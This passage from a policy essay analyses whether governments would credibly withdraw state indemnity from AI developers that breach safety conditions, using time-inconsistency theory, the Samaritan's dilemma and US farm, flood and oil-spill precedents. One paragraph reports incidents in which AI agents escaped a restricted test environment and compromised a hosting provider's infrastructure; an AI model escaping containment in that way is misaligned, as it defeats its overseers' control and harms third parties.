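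The developer worth $60 billion would gain $20 million a year from prospective forfeiture. It would save the same $80 million, but its own expected loss would be only $60 million, because bankruptcy would protect it from the rest. For the same reason, a judgment-proof company would not buy such cover voluntarily, which is why Trout thinks insurance has to be compulsory.

Retrospective forfeiture doesn't have this weakness, because the developer has already paid the fee and then receives nothing for it.

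Prospective forfeiture would be a stronger threat if the backstop were free. The developer would save no fees by losing its cover, so the loss would cost it the full $60 million a year. But free cover also removes the reward for being safer that a risk-based fee provides. The subsidy would make the developer more careless, and the government would then try to correct that by threatening to take the subsidy away.

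Past American schemes charged for indemnity, but less than a fair price. Trout notes that the government set nuclear operators' fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. A fee that ignores safety gives the most dangerous companies the best bargain. Those companies would therefore lose the most by forfeiting their indemnity, which is one advantage of such a fee.

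Real companies are not perfectly risk-neutral, and some need insurance to do business at all. Allen writes in a paper for CSIS that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot show that they have the right cover. But the largest developers can manage without insurance. Allen reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet.

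The threat is much stronger if the law forbids a developer to operate without cover. Allen gives an example from shipping. Almost every major oil port requires tankers to have liability insurance before they can unload, so in 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off that insurance.

In a compulsory AI scheme, losing cover would likewise amount to a ban on operating. For a developer making $5 million a day, a 30-day ban would cost $150 million. Even with only a one-in-five chance that the state discovered the breach and acted, the expected cost would be $30 million, five times the $6 million from retrospective forfeiture. The state could also impose the ban without waiting for a disaster. But a government can suspend an operating licence without offering any indemnity, so this is really an argument for licensing.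 It is also unclear whether a state would shut down a developer whose models it uses.

### Why a good government might break its word

Much of this depends on the chance that the state acts, and there is a general reason to expect that chance to be low. A policy can be the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

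Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build a dam, but people who expect it to protect any houses that exist will build there anyway, and the government will then build the dam.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government makes the best choice at each date, given what has already happened and given that it will choose the same way in future. They prove, for two periods, that a consistent policy is usually not the best one. A government that sets its later policy in advance can consider how expecting that policy will change people's earlier behaviour, but a government that waits until the later date ignores this effect because the earlier behaviour has already happened. The two approaches lead to the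 same policy only if expectations have no effect on earlier behaviour, or if the change in behaviour makes no difference to society. Neither exception applies to forfeiture, because its purpose is to change what developers do before a disaster.

The problem arises even though the government in their model considers the entire future. It can also arise without corruption or conflict between social groups. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it appears even in a society where every household has the same tastes. An honest and competent government could therefore waive a forfeiture for good reasons, and developers could predict that it would.

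Governments do keep some promises of this type, such as patents, which are Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once an invention exists, it would be most efficient to let everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose cancelling each patent as soon as the inventor has finished work. But a patent holder can go to court to defend the patent, whereas the victims of an AI disaster would want the government to pay, and none of them would gain from making it carry out its threat.

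A rule can remove discretion if it is simple enough. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example "no flood relief, period", and distinguishes such rules from more complicated ones that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A conditional indemnity has to be the more complicated kind, because someone must decide whether a breach was serious, deliberate and connected to the disaster. Each decision is a chance to avoid imposing the penalty.

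### What one developer expects of the others

King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, modeled the flood plain as a small game. In an illustrative version, each person has an income of 100 and values living on the plain at 5. Without a dam, floods cut a resident's income to 60, and a dam costs everyone 20 in tax. Living elsewhere with no dam is then worth 100, living on the plain with a dam is worth 85, and living there without one is worth 65.

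If the government can bind itself not to build a dam, everyone stays off the plain. If it can't, there are two stable outcomes. When people expect few others to live on the plain, they expect no dam and stay away. When they expect many others to live there, they know that a dam is coming and that they will pay for it wherever they live, so they move in, because 85 on the plain is better than 80 elsewhere. Everyone then ends up worse off than if they had all stayed away.

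Something similar could happen with AI developers. A government might withdraw one developer's cover while the others kept operating. But if every developer had stopped running the same test, withdrawing cover from all of them could threaten the whole industry, and the government would be more tempted to grant a waiver. Each developer would therefore be less likely to lose its cover for a breach if its rivals were in breach too.

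King also considered a lone resident who chooses before the government does. This person stays off the plain, even though the government would build a dam, because they would have to pay for it alone. If taxpayers elsewhere paid for the dam, the resident would have 105 on the plain and would move in. A large developer can also affect what the government does, but taxpayers would pay for its waiver.

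### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan studied the same difficulty in charity in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. A Samaritan wants to help someone in need but also wants that person to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out Buchanan's main version, in which each side ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The Samaritan's ranking comes first in each pair.

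| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient sees this and stops working, which leaves the Samaritan with its second-best outcome. Sescon finds the same result whichever of them moves first.

If the Samaritan could promise to help only a recipient who works, the recipient would work, because it would then get an outcome it ranks 3 instead of one it ranks 1. A conditional indemnity is an attempt to make that kind of promise. But if the recipient stops working anyway, the Samaritan still prefers helping, which it ranks 3, to refusing, which it ranks 1. The promise therefore works only if something prevents the Samaritan from reconsidering.

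In Buchanan's other version, the Samaritan prefers to help only if the person stops working. This is closer to a waiver, since a state has nothing to waive for a compliant developer. There are now two stable outcomes: the person works without help, or stops working and is helped. Whoever commits first gets the outcome they prefer, which would be the state if it could truly bind itself, or the developer if it breached first and left the state to react.

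Refusing help is painful for the Samaritan in the short run, even where it would be better in the long run. According to an essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Buchanan thought people needed "strategic courage" to accept that pain and believed that modern societies had largely lost it. He saw the same pattern in law enforcement. If punishing a violation is worse for the victim than putting up with it, the victim has no reason to punish, and the offender can ignore the rule.

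The AI case is harder than Buchanan's in one respect. Buchanan's Samaritan refuses help to the person who chose not to work, but a state that withdraws a developer's indemnity may leave the developer's victims unpaid.

### Working backwards from the disaster

The whole sequence has four steps:

1. The state announces that a developer in breach will lose its cover.
2. The developer decides whether to comply.
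3. A disaster happens, and investigators prove the breach.
4. The state either enforces the forfeiture or waives it.

Predicting the outcome means working backward from the last step, step 4. By then, the breach and the disaster have already happened, so enforcement is the state's best choice only if the future benefits outweigh the future drawbacks. The benefits are the money the state saves, the future breaches it deters, and any political reward for being tough. The drawbacks are victims' uncompensated losses, the disruption if the developer collapses, and the legal fight.

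In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the state pays $80 billion if it honours the indemnity. If it enforces the forfeiture and the developer can pay $60 billion, the victims receive that plus $20 billion from the insurers and the pool. The state could pay the remaining $20 billion and still save $60 billion, which is a strong reason to enforce the forfeiture.

But a developer's value lies largely in its staff, reputation and expected profits, and much of that could vanish after a disaster. Suppose selling the company raises only $25 billion. The state would save that amount, but would still have to pay $55 billion to compensate the victims in full. If closing the company also did $40 billion of damage to the rest of the economy, a waiver would be $15 billion better, even before counting the owners' losses.

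A developer that foresees this at step 2 puts the chance of enforcement at zero. The expected penalty is then also zero, so the developer breaches whenever it gains anything by doing so, and the announcement at step 1 has no effect.

If the sale would raise $50 billion, enforcement is the better choice by $10 billion. The developer then faces the full $30 million a year and avoids any breach that gains it less than that. It would still skip the test that costs it $35 million. Nobody can know these amounts in advance, and a figure like 20 per cent is the developer's guess about which situation will arise. The developer can also influence the outcome by making itself harder to replace.

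### Would a reputation for toughness be enough?

A state might enforce a costly forfeiture once to frighten every other developer. That is a good reason to be tough if the state expects to use the threat often. But if five developers each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster a year, the state would face one about every 200 years, and a president serving a four-year term would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. Few of the people who benefited from the reputation for toughness would still be in office, or even alive, when the next disaster happened.

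The future benefit of enforcement can still be substantial. Suppose guaranteed enforcement would stop each of the five developers from committing a breach that raises its annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. Preventing each breach would save society an average of $50 million a year, or $250 million for all five. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, that benefit is worth $5 billion today, which is too little to justify enforcement in the example above, where a waiver was $15 billion better.

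If all the risks were ten times greater, the same benefit would be worth $50 billion and enforcement would clearly be the better choice. So the reputation argument is much stronger if AI disasters are fairly common. It also depends on developers learning the right lesson from one case. A rival could conclude that the government had punished an unpopular or easily replaced company and would treat a more important one differently.

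Smaller incidents happen far more often and could give the state some practice at enforcement. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks that summer. In one of them, OpenAI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Had an indemnity existed, the state could have responded to such incidents by suspending or reducing cover, which would have shown developers that it took breaches seriously.

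A record like that would help, but mainly by making threats of small penalties more credible. Suspending a company's cover for a week while nobody is waiting for compensation is much easier than refusing to pay $80 billion after a disaster, so developers would be right to doubt that a state that had done the first would do the second.

Withdrawing the indemnity could also damage the state's reputation for keeping its promises to pay. Insurers, lenders and customers may have relied on the indemnity, and a disputed forfeiture could make them doubt the whole scheme. A government worried about this would have a reason to waive the forfeiture.

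### The expectation of relief

Developers may expect government help even after they have formally lost their cover, and this "charity hazard" makes the problem worse. According to Trout, it requires a disaster large enough to demand an emergency response and an industry important enough to the economy or national security for the government to prop it up. Trout thinks AI already meets the first condition, since nobody can yet rule out catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Trout also thinks AI is increasingly likely to meet the second.

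Even without a bailout, the government could reduce the developer's losses by paying for the emergency response, compensating victims directly, or giving the developer cheap loans and new contracts. If generous relief persuades victims not to sue, for example, the developer may avoid paying damages, unless the law lets the government claim the money back from the developer.

Official statements made before a disaster are weak evidence that a state would carry out the threat after one. Treasury Secretary Bessent refused in September 2026 to take on AI companies' liability, but that refusal belongs at step 1 of the sequence, when it is easy to be tough.

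Helping victims and rescuing the developer are separate decisions, however, and Trout's argument is stronger for the first. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for which companies were clearly responsible, and found that government charity appeared quite limited. The companies relied on the government's emergency services and money at first, though they ultimately paid the government back. The government might treat an AI developer that could pay in a similar way, but it would face a harder choice if the developer could not pay.

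A formal backstop can make ad hoc bailouts less likely. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, credit the American terrorism insurance programme with avoiding such bailouts by fixing in advance how the government and insurers share losses. When total losses are below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums.

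This protects the public budget, but it spreads the cost over many companies that had nothing to do with the attack. If an AI scheme copied it unchanged, the state would also have less reason to enforce a forfeiture, since the Treasury would expect to get its money back either way.

### Public anger

Conversely, the public might be so angry that the government punishes AI companies too much. Trout notes that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash that badly damaged its profits and slowed its expansion. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in countries such as Germany and Switzerland.

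Anger could make a forfeiture easier to enforce. Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, found that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma, and added to the model the displeasure of helping someone who gives nothing in return. Voters who learned that a developer had concealed a dangerous test result would presumably feel that displeasure strongly. In the four-step sequence, this displeasure would appear as a political reward for enforcement, which might outweigh the economic damage.

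The threat of forfeiture deters developers only to the extent that the government would treat compliant developers better than those in breach. For example, after a disaster, an angry government might be 90 per cent likely to ruin a developer in breach and 70 per cent likely to ruin a compliant one. At a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the developer in breach would expect to lose $54 million a year and the compliant one $42 million. Compliance would therefore save only $12 million a year, even though both developers face large expected losses.

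Complying is worth more if the conditions make a disaster less likely. If compliance halves the chance of a disaster, the compliant developer's expected loss falls to $21 million, and complying saves it $33 million. Public anger of this kind works rather like strict liability. It encourages developers to take precautions they believe will work, but gives them little reason to take those they regard as paperwork.

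A backlash against a whole industry also weakens each company's incentive to be careful, because careful companies suffer for the mistakes of careless ones. It can make breaches harder to prove, too. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. AI developers that feared a backlash would have the same reason to keep a rival's breach quiet.

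On the other hand, American nuclear operators responded to the accident by creating an institute to inspect one another's plants, which Trout considers unusually effective self-regulation. AI developers may monitor one another more out of fear of a backlash than because one of them could lose its indemnity.

### Rescue and backlash together

Trout suggests that bailouts and backlash are "mutually exclusive to an extent", so anyone who expects a regulatory backlash should expect less charity hazard. This is true of the most extreme outcomes, since a government cannot both save a company and destroy it. An angry public also plausibly makes a rescue politically harder.

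But a government could rescue the developer that caused the disaster, because hospitals and banks use its models, and then impose strict new rules on every developer. Officials may have to decide on a rescue within days, while legislation can take years. Governments rescued banks in the financial crisis of 2008 and then tightened banking rules.

This combination would weaken deterrence. If the new rules cost five developers a total of $10 billion, shared equally, the developer that caused the disaster would pay $2 billion instead of losing $60 billion. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, that $2 billion adds $2 million to its expected annual costs. Its four rivals would each pay the same amount, even if they had followed every rule.

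The government's response would probably depend on how easily other companies could replace the developer. If customers could switch to a rival within a few days, the government could satisfy public anger by letting the developer fail. If they could not, the government would be much more likely to rescue it and then impose new rules on everyone.

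## What governments have done when protected parties broke the rules

If this reasoning is right, we would expect governments to often let rule-breakers keep their benefits, especially after a disaster or when enforcement would hurt many voters. No government has had to decide whether to withdraw an AI indemnity, but American officials have faced similar decisions about farmers, flood-prone towns and an oil company. Farmers and homeowners mostly kept their benefits. The oil company, BP, paid far more than its legal liability cap required, but it gave up the cap before any court took it away.

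### Farm conservation rules

Since 1985, American farmers have risked losing federal farm payments if they let vulnerable soil erode or if they drain wetlands to plant crops. A farmer with highly erodible land must follow an approved conservation plan, which might mean rotating crops or leaving the remains of the last harvest on the ground. By the early 2000s, the benefits at stake were worth more than $20 billion a year.

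The Department of Agriculture's Natural Resources Conservation Service inspects the land and decides whether a farmer has broken the rules. The department's Farm Service Agency withholds the money, but the farmer can first appeal to the agency's county committee, whose members are mostly farmers elected by other local farmers. The committee can waive the penalty if it thinks the farmer acted in good faith, without intending to break the rules.

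The best figures on how this worked come from *Agricultural Conservation* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. From 1993 to 2001, the Farm Service Agency waived 4,948 of 8,118 violation findings, or 61 per cent. The agency gave back $40.4 million of the $59.6 million that farmers stood to lose, and other officials and the courts gave back another $6.5 million. Farmers ultimately lost $12.4 million, or 21 per cent of the original penalties.

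GAO reviewed the records of 48 waivers and found no clear explanation for 34 of them. In one Nebraska case, a committee waived eight violations by a farmer whom inspectors had already excused 16 times in three years. Some inspectors said this made them less inclined to report violations.

Many violations probably never reached a committee. In 2000 and 2001, conservation staff made about 2.1 million visits to give farmers technical help, but formally recorded a problem in only 22 cases. Staff told GAO that farmers would stop asking for help if a visit could lead to a penalty.

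The size of the penalty may also have mattered. Until 1996, officials could take away part of a farmer's payments. A law that year removed this option for most violations, so a committee had to either excuse the farmer or take everything. According to GAO's annual figures, farmers lost 27 per cent of the money at stake in the crop years 1993 to 1996, but only 11 per cent from 1997 to 2001. The average amount at stake rose from about $6,000 per farmer in 1993 to nearly $38,000 in 2001.

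One would expect this if officials are reluctant to impose large penalties. But the 1996 law also made good-faith waivers easier to get. The number of farmers in violation fell from 2,860 in 1993 to 170 in 2001, partly because inspectors carried out fewer reviews, and the remaining cases may have been quite different from the earlier ones.

Despite all this, farmers' behaviour changed a great deal. Erosion on the land covered by the rules fell by about 35 per cent between 1982 and 1997. Farmers converted 235,000 acres of wetland a year before 1985, but only 27,000 a year from 1992 to 1997. GAO could not say how much of the change was due to the rules, because new equipment and farming methods also gave farmers reasons to conserve soil.

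The expected penalty was probably too small to explain how farmers behaved. In 2001, inspectors reviewed about 17,700 of the 4.5 million tracts of land potentially subject to the rules, or roughly one in 250. If a farmer in breach had $38,000 at stake, and a reviewed farmer could expect to lose 21 per cent of it, the expected loss was only about $30 a year. Either farmers feared the penalty much more than these numbers justified, or other influences were mostly responsible. A penalty that officials rarely impose can still deter people who do not know how rare it is, but AI developers with lawyers and lobbyists would be much more likely to find out.

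### Crop insurance and the broken promise

The farm conservation cases arose in ordinary years. Crop insurance is a better test of what a government does after a loss, because farmers had agreed in writing to go without help.

Congress passed emergency aid for farmers in nearly every crop year between 1987 and 1994, and paid it whether or not they had bought insurance. A 1994 reform was supposed to end this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crop Insurance and Risk Management* (1996), the reform required farmers to take a minimum level of insurance if they wanted most other farm benefits. This coverage was almost free, at $50 per crop in each county. The reform also required Congress to offset any new emergency aid with spending cuts elsewhere.

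Insurance coverage rose sharply to more than 80 per cent of eligible land in 1995. But many farmers disliked being required to insure, and Congress dropped the requirement after one year (Dismukes and Glauber, 2005, *Why Hasn't Crop Insurance Eliminated Disaster Assistance?*). The 1996 farm bill instead let farmers refuse insurance for a crop and keep their other benefits if they waived, in writing, any right to disaster aid for it. Some later accounts date this waiver to the 1994 reform.

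In the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *General Administrative Regulations; Federal Crop Insurance Reform Act of 1994* (1996), officials predicted that the waiver would mainly appeal to farmers with small policies, who expected to get back less than the $50 fee. Signing it was a reasonable bet for these farmers even if they believed the threat to withhold help, and a better one if they expected Congress to help them anyway.

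Congress did help farmers who had signed waivers. Crop prices fell sharply in late 1997, and some regions had several bad harvests in a row. In 1998 Congress passed a package of nearly $6 billion, about half for farmers' incomes and most of the rest for crop losses. Under official guidance from February 1999 (FindLaw, *Crop Loss Disaster Assistance Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 1999), signing a waiver "will not prevent producers from receiving a disaster program payment". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Crop Insurance and the Agriculture Risk Protection Act of 2000* confirms that the later aid laws let farmers receive payments despite their waivers.

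Uninsured farmers did get slightly less aid than insured ones. The programme for 1998 losses covered the part of a loss above 35 per cent of normal production, and paid 65 per cent of a standard price for insured crops but 60 per cent for uninsured ones. For a farmer who lost an entire crop worth $100,000 at that price, the programme would count $65,000 of the loss and pay $42,250 if the crop was insured or $39,000 if it was not, before any reduction to keep the programme within its budget. Under the waiver, the uninsured farmer should have received no aid. Instead, the aid was only $3,250 lower than for an insured farmer, though the uninsured farmer also had no insurance payout.

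Congress attached a new condition to the disaster aid. Under the Commodity Credit Corporation's *1998 Single-Year and Multi-Year Crop Loss Disaster Assistance Program* (1999), recipients who had not insured all their insurable crops in 1998 had to buy insurance for the next two years or pay damages, though the February guidance said that waivers might be available in certain circumstances. The government still uses this approach. Farmers who took money from the Emergency Relief Program had to insure the same crop afterwards at a coverage level of at least 60 per cent, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Additional Emergency Relief Program February 2023* (2023).

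This case suggests that a strict statute may not solve the problem. Congress itself changed the rules after the losses, rather than officials bending them for their neighbours. Even if an AI law automatically ended the indemnity of a developer in breach, a later Congress could pass another law to pay the money anyway.

Farmers also appear to have responded to the prospect of aid. Deryugina and Kirwan (2016), in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, found that Congress provided emergency crop aid every year from 1990 to 2010, at an average of $1.8 billion a year. The aid's effect on farmers is hard to measure because a county with worse weather may both receive more aid and buy more insurance. The economists therefore used changes in the share of each county's voters who had backed a third-party candidate in the latest presidential election. These changes should affect aid, since politicians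 have a reason to send money to voters they might win over, but should have little to do with farming risk.

They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in expected aid cut farmers' spending on insurance premiums by 2 per cent. Farmers chose less generous policies and also spent less on labour and fertiliser. The estimate depends on third-party voting being linked to insurance only through aid, which is plausible because farmers are a small part of the electorate. It measures the effect of aid in general, not of the broken waivers in particular. But it is some of the best evidence that charity hazard is real, even when help is uncertain and the government already pays much of the cost of insurance.

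### Flood insurance in Lee County

The National Flood Insurance Program sells federal flood insurance in places that adopt and enforce building rules for flood-prone land. Places that do more than the minimum earn discounts for their residents. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, can take the discounts away if a local government fails to do what it agreed to do.

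Hurricane Ian devastated Lee County, in south-west Florida, in September 2022. In late March 2024, FEMA said it would remove the discounts from four of the county's towns and cities and from the land outside them, starting on 1 October. The agency blamed a large amount of unpermitted building work, missing records and poor monitoring of flood-prone areas, according to the Lehigh Acres Citizen's *Lee County to address FEMA’s decision to yank its 25% discount* (2024).

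The discounts were 20 to 25 per cent and saved policyholders $35 million to $40 million that year, according to E&E News' *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty*. Without them, the average premium would rise by about $300 a year. This penalty was mild compared with those in the schemes described so far, because it would have raised future premiums without affecting anybody's claim for damage from Ian.

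Local leaders were furious all the same. The county complained that the decision seemed "punitive" and came without notice, but FEMA told the local broadcaster WGCU (2024) that it had warned officials earlier. Claims Journal's *FEMA* (2024) reported that the mayor of Cape Coral, one of the affected cities, called FEMA "the villain in this nightmare". Two House members and both of Florida's senators wrote to FEMA's head to demand a reversal.

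FEMA had told the county that it could not appeal, but by 9 April, less than two weeks after the announcement, the agency had paused the decision, according to Cape Coral Breeze's *Officials welcome FEMA’s decision to ‘pause’ action impacting flood insurance discounts* (2024). FEMA gave the five communities another 30 days to find the missing records. It later let the area outside the towns keep its discount while the county prepared a plan to fix the remaining problems. Cape Coral Breeze's *Lee County maintains Community Rating System classification and NFIP policyholder discounts* (2024) reported that FEMA confirmed in November that residents there would keep the full 25 per cent discount.

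The county spent months submitting documents, and local officials had said from the start that they had already resolved most of the issues, so they may have persuaded FEMA that it had been wrong. Alternatively, the threat may have worked by making the county do work it should have done earlier. Neither explanation fits the first reversal very well, because the county had little time to produce new evidence between the announcement and the pause. The political pressure had begun immediately, so FEMA may simply have given in that time.

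FEMA still threatened one community damaged by Ian with probation from 18 November 2024, in a notice to policyholders there. Each policyholder would pay a $50 surcharge and lose any discount the following April, and the community could not earn discounts again until at least two years after the probation ended. If it still failed to fix the problems, FEMA could suspend it from the insurance programme.

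Suspension is a much harsher penalty than losing a discount, because residents of a suspended community cannot buy or renew federal flood insurance. Yet FEMA routinely suspends communities. When it issues a new flood map, the local government has to adopt matching building rules by a fixed date. FEMA publishes a list of places that have not yet done so, and those that miss the deadline are suspended until they comply.

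These suspensions are probably easier to carry out because there is little to dispute. A town either has or has not adopted the required rules, and it can usually end its suspension by adopting them. Many of the places involved are small, and few have just had a major flood. In Lee County, by contrast, FEMA had to judge how well local officials had supervised repairs to many damaged homes, and the residents who would bear the consequences of those officials' mistakes were still recovering from a hurricane.

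### Oil spills and the cap BP gave up

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, limits what a company owes for a spill, but a company can lose that protection. In 2010, a company responsible for an offshore well had to pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, but no more than $75 million for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income.

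The cap did not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation by the company or its contractors. A company could also lose the cap by failing to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up. The rule on regulations is unusually strict because the breach does not have to be deliberate, whereas a rocket company loses its federal indemnity only for wilful misconduct.

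In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP, which operated the well, soon promised to pay all legitimate claims regardless of the legal cap on its liability. In June, after a meeting with President Obama, it agreed to set aside $20 billion to pay claims. In October, it told a federal court that it was waiving the cap but denied that it had been grossly negligent.

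BP had good reasons to waive the cap on its liability. One breach of a safety regulation might have been enough to remove the cap, and a long fight over it would have made the company even more unpopular. Some senators wanted to raise the limit to $10 billion and apply the change to this spill. BP also needed the government's permission to keep drilling in the Gulf. Still, the waiver was not inevitable. Transocean, which owned the rig, asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law.

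If BP had fought to keep the cap instead of waiving it, people who had lost their livelihoods might have waited years to learn how much they could claim. A federal judge did not find BP grossly negligent until September 2014, more than four years after the explosion, in a ruling on pollution penalties. In 2015 BP agreed to pay $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and five states. The company later put its total costs at more than $65 billion, including clean-up costs and penalties that the cap had never covered.

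The BP case is the best counterexample to the prediction of weak enforcement. BP was responsible for a disaster and lost a valuable legal protection, and the government pressed it hard to pay, even suspending it from new federal contracts in 2012. But the case is a weak test of whether officials would have imposed the penalty themselves, because BP conceded before a court had to decide. BP could also afford to concede, since it had made a profit of about $16.6 billion in 2009 and could spread its payments over many years.

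Despite the public mood, Congress never passed the higher cap. In 2014 the Department of the Interior raised the limit to about $134 million to account for inflation, which was still tiny compared with the damage from Deepwater Horizon.

### Why some penalties held

| Case | Penalty at stake | Who would bear it | When the decision came | Who could relent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm conservation | Farm payments, on average about $7,400 per farmer | Individual farmers | In ordinary years | Committees of local farmers | Farmers lost 21 per cent of the money |
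| Crop insurance waivers | All disaster aid for the crop | Uninsured farmers | After the loss | Congress | Congress paid, at a slightly lower rate |
| Lee County discounts | About $300 a year per policy | Homeowners | 18 months after the hurricane | FEMA | The area outside the towns kept its discount |
| Routine flood suspensions | Access to federal flood insurance | Residents | Usually with no recent disaster | FEMA, with little discretion | FEMA regularly enforces them |
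| Deepwater Horizon | The $75 million cap | BP | After the loss | Courts | BP waived the cap and paid |

The size of the penalty alone does not explain these results. BP paid tens of billions of dollars, while FEMA backed away from a penalty that would have cost Lee County households a few hundred dollars a year each. That penalty would have fallen on many voters who had done nothing wrong, whereas BP was a single company that most Americans blamed for the disaster.

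Timing also matters less than the theory of time inconsistency suggests. The crop insurance case fits the theory almost perfectly, because Congress demanded a promise before the losses and ignored it afterwards. But county committees excused most farmers when there had been no disaster. Committee members lived alongside the farmers they judged, and the inspectors did not much like acting as police. An AI regulator whose staff hoped to work for the developers they supervised might be lenient for similar reasons, even without a disaster.

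Discretion seems to matter more. The committees had to decide whether a neighbour had acted in good faith, a question with no objective answer, while a flood official applying a fixed deadline has little to decide. Some conditions for AI developers could be as easy to check as that deadline, such as whether a developer submitted an audit report by 1 March. It is much harder to judge whether the developer adequately tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and a failure to do so is more likely to matter in a disaster.

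### Applying this to AI

None of these cases involves a company losing a state indemnity after a disaster. The closest existing scheme is the federal promise to indemnify rocket companies, but no launch accident has been costly enough to make the government pay. Researchers therefore have to reason from cases that only partly resemble an AI indemnity.

These cases do not give a reliable probability that a government would enforce its conditions against an AI developer. The 21 per cent of penalties that farmers paid is close to the 20 per cent chance of enforcement in the earlier example of a developer skipping a test, but this is a coincidence. The farm figure covers thousands of small decisions, while a government might have to decide about an AI developer once in several decades.

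These cases probably also make governments look more lenient than they are. Auditors and journalists investigate when officials fail to enforce a rule, or when a penalty causes an outcry. A small town that loses its flood insurance because it missed a deadline rarely makes national news. All these cases come from the United States, where a member of Congress can win votes by protecting local farmers or homeowners from a federal agency. Governments elsewhere may behave differently.

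Like BP, an AI developer would be a large company that the public blamed for a disaster, and it could not expect the sympathy that farmers receive. But it might be harder to replace than BP, since motorists could easily buy petrol from another company.

The kind of penalty would also matter. Removing a cap on an AI developer's liability would resemble the oil spill case, because the victims would gain from the penalty. Removing the developer's indemnity would put the government in the position Congress faced in 1998, when the law barred payment but many people had suffered losses and needed the money. The AI developer's victims would have a stronger case than the farmers did, because they would never have signed anything.

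## Penalising the developer while still paying victims

Most people harmed by an AI disaster would have had no dealings with the developer and no way to check whether it met the safety conditions. If the state withdraws the indemnity after the disaster, they bear part of the penalty, and the less the developer can afford to pay them, the larger that part is.

Suppose that a disaster does $100 billion of harm under the illustrative scheme, and the developer forfeits its state cover. The insurers and the industry pool still pay $20 billion, and the developer owes the other $80 billion. What the victims receive depends on the developer's assets:

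| Developer's assets | Insurers and pool pay | Developer pays | Victims' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | nothing |
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $75 billion |

In the last case, the victims lose $15 for every $1 that the developer loses.

This shortfall also weakens the threat. A government that enforced the forfeiture would leave $75 billion of losses unpaid to take $5 billion from one company. Few ministers would want to defend that, so the developer can expect a waiver. The victims' hardship adds no deterrence, because the developer loses its $5 billion whether or not the victims are paid in full.

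A state can avoid the problem by separating what victims receive from what the developer loses. It could bar whoever pays the claims from using the developer's breach against victims, end cover only for later events, take away benefits that belong to the developer alone, or charge the developer more. Versions of all four exist in other industries.

### Paying victims despite the breach

Compulsory motor insurance has dealt with this problem for decades. Suppose a driver hides several convictions to get a cheaper policy and then runs over a cyclist. The lie may entitle the insurer to cancel the policy, but Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 generally requires it to pay the cyclist's court award anyway. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver.

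British insurers could once avoid paying victims by asking a court, even after the accident, to declare that the driver had obtained the policy by misrepresentation. Since November 2019, such a declaration has protected them against victims' claims only if they obtained it before the accident. The change followed a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in *Fidelidade*, a Portuguese case in which the policyholder had lied about who owned and usually drove the vehicle. The court held that the insurer could not rely on the lie to refuse the victims' claims. It had taken a similar view in 1996 in *Bernáldez*, a Spanish case about a drunk driver's policy.

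EU law makes an exception for passengers who knowingly get into a stolen car. An AI statute could likewise exclude a business partner that helped the developer hide a breach, and still pay everyone else.

In Britain, victims of uninsured drivers can claim compensation from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund. Without a similar arrangement for AI developers that had lost their indemnity, victims of an AI disaster could find it harder to get compensation than victims of uninsured drivers do.

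Motor insurance is better evidence that a state can protect victims than that it can deter rule-breakers. Few drivers could repay an award of several million pounds, so insurers bear much of the cost and pass it on to honest customers. Much of the deterrence has to come from fines and driving bans.

In an AI scheme, the state would pay victims its $80 billion whatever the developer had done, then recover the money from the developer, a right called recourse. The developer with $200 billion would repay everything, but the one with $5 billion would repay only that amount, and taxpayers would bear the $75 billion that the victims would otherwise have lost.

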